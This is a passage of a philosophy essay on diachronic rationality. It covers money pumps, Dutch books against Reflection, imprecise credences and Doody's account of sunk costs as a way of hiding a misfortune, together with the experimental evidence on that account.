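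Rabinowicz gives an example much closer to the fruit trade. A couple own everything jointly, but each can trade without asking the other. Suppose the wife prefers a piano to a boat and a boat to a caravan, while the husband prefers a caravan to a piano. They start with a boat. A dealer charges the wife a fee to exchange it for a piano, then charges the husband to exchange the piano for a caravan, then charges the wife again to exchange the caravan for the boat. The couple have paid three fees to end up with the boat they started with, although neither has circular preferences.

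The couple would do better if they coordinated, but Rabinowicz denies that either spouse is irrational for acting alone. He thinks the same is true of one person at different times. More control over your later choices would be useful, but rationality doesn't require it. On this view, the fruit trader's loss shows only that the trader used the same money to act on two different sets of preferences.

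The comparison is not perfect, because we expect people to plan their own lives more closely than their spouse's. But if the trader seems irrational because of that expectation, the loss of ten cents is not the reason. We would need an independent argument that people are required to plan, and the planning requirements we considered earlier apply only to people who have formed an intention.

### Expecting your beliefs to go wrong

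Beliefs can also change in ways you can foresee and don't endorse. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) imagines that you are sure you can't drive safely after ten drinks, but also sure that after ten drinks you would be certain you could. You then violate Reflection, the principle that you should trust your later credences.

A bookmaker can try to profit from this with a diachronic Dutch book. Suppose your credence that you will have ten drinks tonight is 1/2. The bookmaker offers you one bet while you are sober and another if you get drunk. The payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows.

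| What happens | Sober bet | Drunk bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| You don't have ten drinks | −1 | not offered | −1 |
| You have ten drinks and can drive safely | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| You have ten drinks and can't drive safely | +2 | −3 | −1 |

By itself, the sober bet looks good. You are sure you couldn't drive safely after ten drinks, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Once drunk, you are sure you can drive, so you expect to gain 1 from the drunk bet. But if you accept each bet when he offers it, you lose 1 whatever happens.

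Maher objects to van Fraassen's argument for Reflection on the grounds that you would see this loss coming. If you know the bookmaker will offer you the drunk bet and you will accept it, the sober bet is worth −1 to you, so you refuse it. You behave like the fruit trader who is sure their taste will reverse.

Maher adds that if you aren't sure the bookmaker will return, you might reasonably take the chance. We can work out when, using Maher's payoffs. Let *s* be your credence that he will offer you the drunk bet if you have ten drinks. The sober bet is then worth

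0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × [s × (−1) + (1 − s) × 2] = 0.5 − 1.5s

You may accept it as long as *s* is at most 1/3. If you accept it and the bookmaker comes back, you lose, but you took a reasonable risk.

Refusing the sober bet doesn't help if the bookmaker is persistent, as Rabinowicz shows with a different set of bets. Suppose, using Maher's figures, that the bookmaker will find you when you are drunk whether or not you bet with him earlier. Without the sober bet, you have an even chance of losing 3, for an expected loss of 1.5, whereas with it you are certain to lose 1. The sober bet insures you against your own drunken judgement, so you should take it even though you know that the two bets together guarantee a loss.

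It would be absurd to conclude that you ought to trust your drunken judgement. Maher gives the example of a drug that will make you certain how a coin has landed but gives you no evidence about it. You can bet on either side, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. If you obeyed Reflection, you would now be sure of winning the bet you will make after taking the drug, so you ought to take the drug. But your certainty would be no more accurate than a guess, so the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50.

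#### Incoherence and self-doubt

Philosophers also use a Dutch book to defend conditionalization, the rule for updating your credences on what you learn. If we ignore the loss in the drinker's case, we seem to have no reason to take it seriously here. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) tries to separate the Dutch book for conditionalization from the one for Reflection by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. People who violate conditionalization revise their beliefs in a way that their own earlier credences count against, which Briggs considers incoherent. People who violate Reflection may only doubt that their later beliefs will be reliable. That is a less blameworthy defect, and they are right to have this doubt if they have good evidence that their judgement will fail.

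Briggs therefore replaces Reflection with a weaker principle, on which you should obey Reflection only if you are certain that you will update on true evidence by conditionalization. The drinker lacks that certainty, and so does someone who is eating spaghetti now but expects to forget it and to remember later only that they have spaghetti for one dinner in ten. Under Reflection, this person would have to lower their credence that they are eating spaghetti to 0.1, even though they can see it on their plate.

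One of Briggs's own examples comes closer to a change of values. You are agnostic and thinking of joining a doctoral programme where all the professors think people may choose what to believe. You expect that if you join, you will probably come to believe in God. The professors would change your standards for belief without giving you evidence that God exists. Briggs thinks you shouldn't treat your enrolment as evidence for God's existence.

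Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, argues that Briggs's test for coherence is too strict and counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. If Mahtani is right, we need another reason to accept the argument for conditionalization while rejecting the one for Reflection. Either way, we don't need a general test to see that the drinker is right to distrust their later belief.

Like the drinker, someone who foresees a value shift expects to make a later choice on a basis they don't now accept, and an exploiter can use the difference. A principle like Reflection for values would require them to adopt the preference now, on the supposition that they will have it later. Fernando would then have to want portraits of his pets as soon as he was sure he would want them in retirement, which is no more plausible than trusting the drunk driver.

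But the drinker can say that their later belief will be false, because there is a fact about whether they can drive. The contestant who may come to prefer skiing can't say this about their later preference, unless one holiday really is better than the other. They can expect their judgement to change without expecting it to get worse. So exploitability doesn't prove irrationality in either case, but only the drinker's loss shows that their thinking has gone wrong.

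### Imprecise credences

So far, the exploited person's attitudes have changed between offers or been cyclic. Philosophers have also asked whether people with imprecise credences can be exploited. For example, someone might have so little evidence about a claim H that their credence in it is a range from 0.1 to 0.8. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses a variant of the diachronic Dutch book argument to conclude that perfectly rational people always have precise credences.

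Suppose someone offers you two bets on H, one after the other, and you know that both are coming. One pays $15 if H is false and costs you $10 if H is true. The other pays $15 if H is true and costs you $10 if H is false. Taking both guarantees you $5. A person with a precise credence will always want at least one of them, because the bet against H is favourable at any credence below 0.6 and the bet on H at any credence above 0.4. But if your credence is imprecise and ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet looks bad on part of that range. If that permits you to refuse each bet, you can give up a sure $5 without doing anything forbidden.

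Sarah Moss defends imprecise credences against this kind of argument by comparing them to moral dilemmas. Someone torn between two obligations can identify with one and act on it while still feeling the pull of the other. Similarly, you can identify with one precise credence in your range and act on that. If you identify with a credence of 0.7 in H when considering the bet against H, its expected value is 0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 10 = −$2.50, so you refuse. If you have changed your mind and identify with 0.3 when considering the bet on H, its expected value is also −$2.50, so you refuse again.

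On this account, you missed the $5 because you changed your mind, much as the contestant missed the voucher by coming to prefer skiing. The defence is plausible if you did change your mind. But some people would refuse both bets because they always dislike betting when they don't know the odds, a trait called *ambiguity aversion*. Bradley's *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories* argues that Moss's rule and two others don't easily account for such people's choices over time. This is a serious objection, since ambiguity aversion is one of the reasons for believing in imprecise credences.

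### Paying to avoid your own later choice

Ambiguity aversion exposes people to money pumps even when they can rank all their options. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) shows this in two steps, one of which also applies to value shifts.

Two urns contain red and black balls. You know that half the balls in the first urn are red, but you don't know the proportion in the second. One ball will be drawn from each urn, and you can hold a ticket that pays $100 if the ball from a given urn is a given colour. If you are ambiguity-averse, you prefer a ticket on the first urn, whichever colour the ticket is on.

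Now suppose you will learn whether the two balls match. If they do, the two tickets on red win or lose together, as do the two tickets on black, so you no longer have a reason to prefer the known urn. If the balls differ, a ticket on red from the known urn wins exactly when a ticket on black from the mystery urn does, and the other two tickets also win or lose together. Preferring the known urn for red then amounts to preferring the mystery urn for black, so you can't prefer the known urn for both colours. You can therefore foresee that, for at least one colour, your preference for the known urn will disappear or reverse whatever you learn.

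Suppose the colour is red, and you hold the ticket on red from the known urn with a $1 charge attached. You can pay another dollar now to keep that ticket for good. Otherwise, you will learn whether the balls match and can then exchange your ticket for the one on red from the mystery urn, which has no charge. You know you would make the exchange, because by then you would no longer prefer the known urn enough to accept its $1 charge. But now you would rather have the known urn with a $2 charge than the mystery urn with none. So you pay the extra dollar, although you could have kept your ticket without paying it by refusing every offer.

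Elga and Gustafsson conclude that ambiguity aversion is irrational if vulnerability to money pumps is a mark of irrationality. They acknowledge in a footnote that the many objections to that assumption still need answers. Their proof also assumes that your ranking of outcomes never changes, so the first step, which derives the reversal from ambiguity aversion, does not apply to value shifts. But the second step needs only a foreseeable reversal, which a value shift can produce.

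Suppose it is morning and you have an apple, which you value 20 cents above a banana. You are certain that by noon you will prefer the banana, and that a friend will then offer to swap one for your apple at no charge. The friend will stay away if you pay two cents now. You currently prefer losing two cents and keeping the apple to ending up with a banana, so you pay. But you could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing the swap at noon. You pay because you foresee the swap, whereas in the earlier example foresight stopped you from paying to borrow an apple.

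You can predict this sure loss, and at both times you would rather have the apple and the two cents, so it is a diachronic tragedy in Hedden's sense. But you also took a predictable sure loss when you paid for the app that logs you off after five minutes, since you could have logged off without it. If such a loss proved irrationality, everyone who pays to bind themselves would be irrational, including people who do so because they know they can't rely on their later choices.

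The ambiguity-averse person is harder to excuse than the apple's owner, who begins the morning with an ordinary preference for apples and an accurate forecast that this preference won't last. The ambiguity-averse person's ranking of outcomes stays the same, and their attitude to unknown odds is enough to produce the reversal whichever answer they get, so a critic can look for the fault in what they think and want at the start.

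## Doody's explanation: the wish to hide a misfortune

Leaving a voucher behind because you have changed your mind looks more foolish than leaving it behind because of a die, even though nobody exploited the contestant who went skiing and they had no sure loss to foresee. Doody thinks the difference depends on what onlookers can work out. Nobody would have known that anything had gone wrong if the contestant had taken box B, whereas in the die bet everyone would have known whichever box the contestant took.

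His argument has six steps:

1. People have a standing desire to be able to tell stories about themselves that are both flattering and plausible.
2. A story in which you changed your mind for no good reason, or lost a bet, is unflattering.
3. In Round 2, taking box B would have fitted a story in which you knew what you wanted, put the voucher with it and went home with both. Taking box A fits no such story.
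4. You therefore had a reason to take box B, even though you now preferred the other trip.
5. If that reason was strong enough, box B served everything you cared about in Round 2 better than box A did.
6. It is irrational to choose an act that serves your present ends worse than another act you could choose.

The requirement in step 6 is synchronic, and supporters of time-slice rationality already accept it. The fault looks diachronic because box B makes for a good story only if you put the voucher there earlier. But your reason for taking box B depends on what you now believe people saw you do. Two contestants with the same memories have the same reason, even if one contestant's memory is false. Doody's explanation is therefore compatible with internalism, unlike a requirement to keep your resolutions.

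In the die bet, the audience knew that the ranch was probably in box B, so they could infer from where you put the voucher that you preferred the ranch. In Round 2, they also know that the ranch is in box A. You can take the ranch without the voucher or the cruise with it, and either way they can tell that you would rather have had both the ranch and the voucher. Taking box B would therefore get you the holiday you like less without hiding your misfortune.

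This also explains why the banana trade looks irrational but buying fire insurance doesn't. If you had kept the apple, your friend could have thought you simply wanted an apple. By paying to swap back, you showed you had spent ten cents for nothing. If your house never burns down, you can't hide that you would have been richer without the policy, because anyone can see the house is still standing.

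### Why people care how they look

Doody defends step 1 by pointing out that people depend on cooperation and have to choose their partners on little evidence. If your preferences are unstable, you are hard to predict and so hard to plan with. If you lose a bet, you may just have been unlucky, but other people rarely know what evidence you had, so they may suspect you chose badly. Casinos sometimes remove or even fire dealers after a long run of bad luck. Doody also cites experiments in which people judged decisions by their results even when they knew everything the decision maker had known.

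Losing a bet on yourself is especially embarrassing because people expect you to have the best evidence about your own tastes. If you can't predict them, other people have little hope of doing so.

So far, this gives you a reason to protect your reputation only as a means to other things. Doody also thinks that people want a flattering story for its own sake, and he compares this to the taste for sweet things. Creatures that liked sweetness did well because sweet foods contain sugar, and people now enjoy artificial sweeteners that contain none. In the same way, people who wanted to look like good teammates cooperated more successfully, and their descendants, or those who learned from them, want to look that way even when it brings no benefit. Doody admits that this history is speculative, but his explanation requires only that people have the desire, however they acquired it.

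### How much hiding has to be worth

Doody doesn't put a figure on how strong the desire must be, but we can work one out for the voucher game. Suppose your preferences have shifted, and you now prefer skiing to the beach by *d* dollars. Let *h* be what it is worth to you, in dollars, to keep the shift hidden. Compared with the beach and no voucher, box A is worth *d* more to you and box B is worth 50 + *h* more. Taking box A is therefore a mistake when

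h > d − 50

Hiding the shift has to be worth more than $10 if *d* is 60, and more than $1,950 if *d* is 2,000. Few people care that much about seeming steady on a game show, so Doody's explanation gives grounds for criticising people who leave the voucher behind for a slight preference, but rarely those who do so for a strong one. That seems right, since it is hard to criticise someone for giving up $50 to get a trip they value at thousands more.

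When we said earlier that box A was the best choice by your Round 2 preferences, we were counting only the trips and the voucher. If you had already taken your reputation into account and still preferred box A, you were right to take it. So on Doody's explanation, an irrational contestant must have overlooked something they cared about or given it too little weight. But Doody doesn't mention any such oversight when he describes the game, and the contestant still seems irrational.

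The wish to hide a shift can also work like binding. Suppose you know in Round 1 that hiding a shift will be worth $20 to you, and that if you come to prefer skiing, you will prefer it by $60. Once the voucher is in box B, you will take box B even if your preference shifts, because the $50 voucher plus the $20 is worth more than $60. This guarantees you the beach and the voucher without the host's help. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Doody cites, defended taking past spending into account on similar grounds. If you know you hate to let a gym membership go unused, you can buy an expensive one to make yourself exercise.

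### When other things matter more

Some people who could hide a misfortune choose not to, and we don't think they are irrational. Doody borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre in which a student has to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his sick mother. He joins the army, completes basic training, then changes his mind and goes home. He would have done better to stay with his mother from the start, and he could have hidden his change of heart by staying in the army.

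Doody thinks the student has the same wish for a good story, but that it matters less here. The choice is so important to his mother and his fellow soldiers that his reputation hardly counts. It wouldn't be irrational for him to refuse an offer of $50 to stay in the army, and Doody thinks the same is true of the chance to look consistent. Months have also gone by, and people forget old plans. A classics scholar doesn't need to explain why he gave up his childhood ambition to drive trains. Finally, the student's decision may change what kind of person he is, and he may then want to impress different people or even disown his earlier plan.

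These points are plausible, but Doody's discussion of timing also suggests a simpler explanation of the game show. He says that when two choices come moments apart, readers tend to assume that you could have settled both at once. If you could have, the loss would be irrational in the value bet but not in the die bet. Readers who make this assumption will therefore judge the two games differently even if they never think about appearances.

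Doody discusses another explanation in a footnote. Sarah Moss suggests that a change of mind tends to look irrational when it is quick, unreflective or repeated, because it may not be genuine. This explanation fits both the student and the contestant, and it doesn't require either to care what anyone thinks.

### What if the audience knew more, or less?

In one of Doody's two games you bet on your values, and in the other you bet on a die. A second difference is that you can hide your loss only in the value bet. We can vary these differences separately to find out which one matters.

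| | You can hide the loss | You can't hide the loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on your values** | you keep your change of mind to yourself | everyone learns that you have changed your mind |
| **Bet on the boxes** | only you had a clue about which prize was where | everyone knew about the die |

If Doody is right, taking box A should seem more irrational in the left column than in the right. If people simply dislike fickleness, it should seem more irrational in the top row than in the bottom.

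Doody considers the bottom-left case. You have private evidence that the ranch is in box B, so you put the voucher there, but the ranch turns out to be in box A. Nobody knows which trip you like better, so you could take the cruise and the voucher and let people think that was your plan. Doody expects you to feel some pressure to do this, although he adds that resisting it needn't be irrational.

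By our formula, if you prefer the ranch by $60, taking it is a mistake when hiding the loss is worth more than $10 to you, just as in the value bet. But taking the ranch doesn't seem foolish. Doody could reply that losing a bet on the boxes is less embarrassing than losing a bet on yourself, so hiding it is worth less. That may be true, but then our judgement depends on what you bet on as well as whether you can hide the result.

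The top-right case is a harder test of Doody's explanation. Suppose the host scans your brain before Round 2 and shows everyone that you now prefer skiing. Taking box B would no longer fool anybody, so the wish to hide a misfortune gives you no reason to take it. If you go skiing and leave the voucher behind, the explanation implies that you should seem no more irrational than someone who lost the die bet, but critics of fickleness would still find you rather silly.

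 Doody could say that such critics are judging your change of heart and not your choice of box.

In his paper on sunk costs, Doody accepts a similar prediction. He says that once everyone knows your preferences have changed, you should feel no pressure to carry on with an old project. He cites several studies in which people were less inclined to carry on once both they and the experimenters clearly understood that investing more would be worse than never having invested, though he describes this evidence as scant.

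### Playing in private

The contestant's behaviour may seem just as irrational if they play alone. Doody expects this, because he thinks people have internalised the desire for a good story and act almost as if someone were always watching. He suggests imagining a "semi-omniscient God" who watches you constantly but knows only the kinds of things your neighbours could know. This observer would see where you put the voucher and which box you took, but not how you felt about skiing, so taking box B would still hide the shift.

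Doody also says that people are an audience for their own behaviour. This is less helpful than the imaginary observer, because it requires you to deceive yourself, and you can hardly hide a change of heart from yourself a minute after having it.

Doody has to explain why a contestant would give up a better holiday when there is nobody to impress. He argues that a community whose members kept up appearances only when they thought others were looking would cooperate less well, because nobody could infer much from what they saw. He compares it to a community whose members lie whenever they think they can get away with it. This explains why the desire is useful to a group, but not what a solitary contestant gains by acting on it. Doody answers that the contestant gets something they want for its own sake, and that expected utility theory doesn't require any further justification.

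### An alien with no reputation to protect

Doody also considers an asocial alien who doesn't care about having a flattering story. The alien still seems irrational if it puts the voucher in box B and then takes box A, even though taking box B would not have satisfied any of its wishes better.

Doody concludes that the alien did nothing irrational, though it seems irrational to us. He suggests that we learned to judge rationality by dealing with other people, so we project our own social desires onto the alien. He admits that this doesn't fully explain our impression, because the desires for sweets and sex are also deeply rooted, yet we can easily imagine people who don't act on them, and we don't call a celibate monk irrational.

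He therefore adds that a good reputation still helps people achieve almost any goal. If you were trapped in a sweet shop for ever, it would be irrational to stick to a diet without sweets, and people are similarly trapped in a social world. This explains why most people should care about their story, but not why the alien should, because the alien isn't trapped with us.

Doody's other suggestion is more relevant to the alien. He thinks we call people irrational partly to express disapproval and to push them into behaving more predictably. When we imagine the alien, we may treat it as a member of our community and react as we would to a neighbour who behaved the same way.

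That could well explain our reaction, but it also weakens the rest of Doody's account. If we call the alien irrational because it is hard to predict, we may call the human contestant irrational for the same reason. We could then explain our reaction without mentioning the contestant's wish to hide anything, and the reaction would not be evidence that the contestant had made a mistake.

There is also some evidence that people don't treat all agents alike. *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* reports that people's predictions about how agents will respond to sunk costs are linked to how capable of regret and frustration they think those agents are. If people adjust their predictions in this way, they may also be able to adjust for an alien's lack of social desires. But this finding is about predicting what an agent will do, which is different from judging whether it is rational.

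Doody wants to show that people are right to think the human contestant typically did something irrational, but wrong to think that it broke a requirement across time. People complain that it was silly to leave $50 behind, whereas Doody thinks the mistake was to turn down a beach holiday the contestant no longer preferred, when taking it would have hidden their change of heart. Someone who heard this explanation might decide that the contestant had done nothing wrong. Doody can reply that people often sense a mistake before they can say what it is, but he would need independent evidence that this is the mistake they sense.

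### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is one you can't recover. Economics textbooks often teach that it is irrational to let such costs affect your decisions. Doody argues that doing so can be reasonable, because carrying on with a project is sometimes a way to hide a misfortune.

Suppose you buy a $100 opera ticket so that you can go if you feel like it, and on the night you would rather stay at home. If you had found the ticket in the street, you would stay at home without hesitation, but because you paid for it, you feel that you ought to go. If you go for that reason, you *honour* the sunk cost. By going, you hide the fact that you paid for the option to go and then didn't want to use it.

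Suppose you rent an expensive raincoat for a camping trip and the weather stays dry. You feel no pressure to wear it. Everyone can see it isn't raining, and people don't usually wear raincoats in the sun, so wearing it would only draw attention to your mistake. Doody adds that you might feel some pressure if your fellow campers belonged to a Society for Raincoat Appreciation, because they might believe you had wanted to wear the coat all along.

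The voucher isn't strictly a sunk cost, since you can still get it by taking box B, so hiding the shift had to make up only the difference between *d* and $50. In the opera case, the $100 is gone whether or not you go. If you would pay $30 to stay at home, going makes sense only if hiding the misfortune is worth at least $30 to you.

Doody considers the objection that someone who goes to the opera to protect their reputation isn't really honouring a sunk cost. If unused tickets exploded, you would have an excellent reason to go, but the reason wouldn't be that you had paid. Doody replies that the reputational reason is much more closely connected to the payment, because staying at home reveals a misfortune only if you paid for the ticket. He also draws on the philosopher Thomas Kelly to argue that the objection doesn't rescue the textbook view that honouring sunk costs is irrational. People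 probably never honour sunk costs if that means caring about past spending and nothing else, and if the term covers the familiar examples, doing so isn't always irrational.

Doody agrees with the textbooks about people who mainly want to make money. If a firm has spent $10 million on a product and would have to spend another $3 million to earn $2 million from it, an owner who cares only about money should stop. An owner who also cares about appearances could reasonably continue if hiding the failure was worth more to them than the further $1 million they would lose.

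#### Redeeming the past

Doody also briefly describes Kelly's explanation of why people honour sunk costs. People may want their past sacrifices to help achieve the good result they were made for. For example, people sometimes say that a country must keep fighting so that its soldiers won't have died in vain. If the country goes on to win, the soldiers' deaths will have contributed to the victory.

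Kelly's idea concerns what a sacrifice achieves, while Doody's concerns what other people can tell. Kelly's seems to fit the war better, since everybody knows about the deaths. Doody objects that Kelly's idea doesn't explain the opera ticket you bought only to keep your options open. You paid to have a choice and you got one, so you don't need to go to the opera to make the payment worthwhile. For the same reason, Kelly's idea does little to explain the case of a contestant who put the voucher in box B because of a prediction and never aimed to go to the beach.

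### What the experiments show

Some of the experiments on sunk costs are relevant to whether people honour sunk costs to hide their own mistakes. None of them tests Doody's cases directly, because none compares a change of values with a lost bet on the outside world.

Doody cites several studies in which people were more likely to keep investing in a project if they felt responsible for a bad initial decision. He also cites a review by Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton, who found no clear cases of animals honouring sunk costs and argued that young children don't honour them either. This would fit his account, since animals and young children probably can't construct flattering life stories. But in 2018 Sweis and colleagues reported that mice and rats do honour sunk costs. If they are right, at least some sunk-cost behaviour has a simpler cause.

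People also honour sunk costs that someone else paid. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) reports eight experiments with 6,076 participants. APS's *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* describes one in which participants imagined deciding whether to keep eating a cake that they, a friend, a colleague or a stranger had bought. The sunk-cost effect appeared even when someone else had bought the cake, and how close that person was to the participant made no clear difference.

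This is awkward for Doody, because finishing a stranger's cake doesn't hide a mistake of your own. He could say that the desire to hide our own misfortunes extends to other people's, but then we would expect it to be stronger for a friend than for a stranger. Kelly's idea applies more easily to other people, since you can want anyone's sacrifice to have been worthwhile.

Olivola also found that it made no difference whether the people who had paid could see the participant honouring the costs. This doesn't show that people ignore their own reputations, because the person who paid is only one possible audience. Doody also expects the desire to influence people in private.

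A rival explanation is that people dislike waste. Doody objects that wearing the rented raincoat would look less wasteful than leaving it in the bag, yet nobody feels pressure to wear it. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* reports four preregistered experiments with 1,481 participants, including some experiments in which the earlier investment could serve a new goal. In the first experiment, another person's effort made participants more likely to persist even though that effort wouldn't have gone to waste. This is evidence that the dislike of waste isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't support Doody's explanation, because the effort was again someone else's.

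People sometimes respond to past costs by giving up. Suppose you buy a house for $300,000, planning to spend $60,000 on renovations, and then prices fall. You could sell it now for $250,000 and lose $50,000, or renovate it, sell it for $330,000 and lose only $30,000. But Chip Heath found that people tend to abandon projects like this once the total cost exceeds the total value. Doody suggests that abandoning the project may hide the misfortune better, because it is less obvious to an observer that investing the money elsewhere is worse. This is less convincing than his account of the opera, since it is easy to notice that someone has sold a house for $50,000 less than they paid. If the wish to hide a misfortune can explain both carrying on and giving up, we need a way to tell in advance which one it will lead to.

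Most of this evidence also comes from what people say they would do. According to *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, the effect is well documented in surveys, but the evidence from actual behaviour is "limited and inconsistent".

In *Doubling-Back Aversion*, Cho and Critcher (2025) report four studies with 2,524 adults in the United States, using tasks that included moving through a virtual-reality world. Participants were reluctant to take a more efficient route to a goal if it meant undoing progress they had already made. They were put off both by losing the progress and by having a larger share of the task ahead of them. They were reluctant because they didn't want to feel that their earlier efforts had been a waste, not because they had misjudged which route was longer.

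Doody could cite this as evidence that people will accept a worse result to protect a flattering view of their own past. But the participants had the same goal throughout, and wanting not to feel that you have wasted your effort is different from wanting to stop other people from noticing. Cho and Critcher also distinguish the effect from the sunk-cost fallacy.
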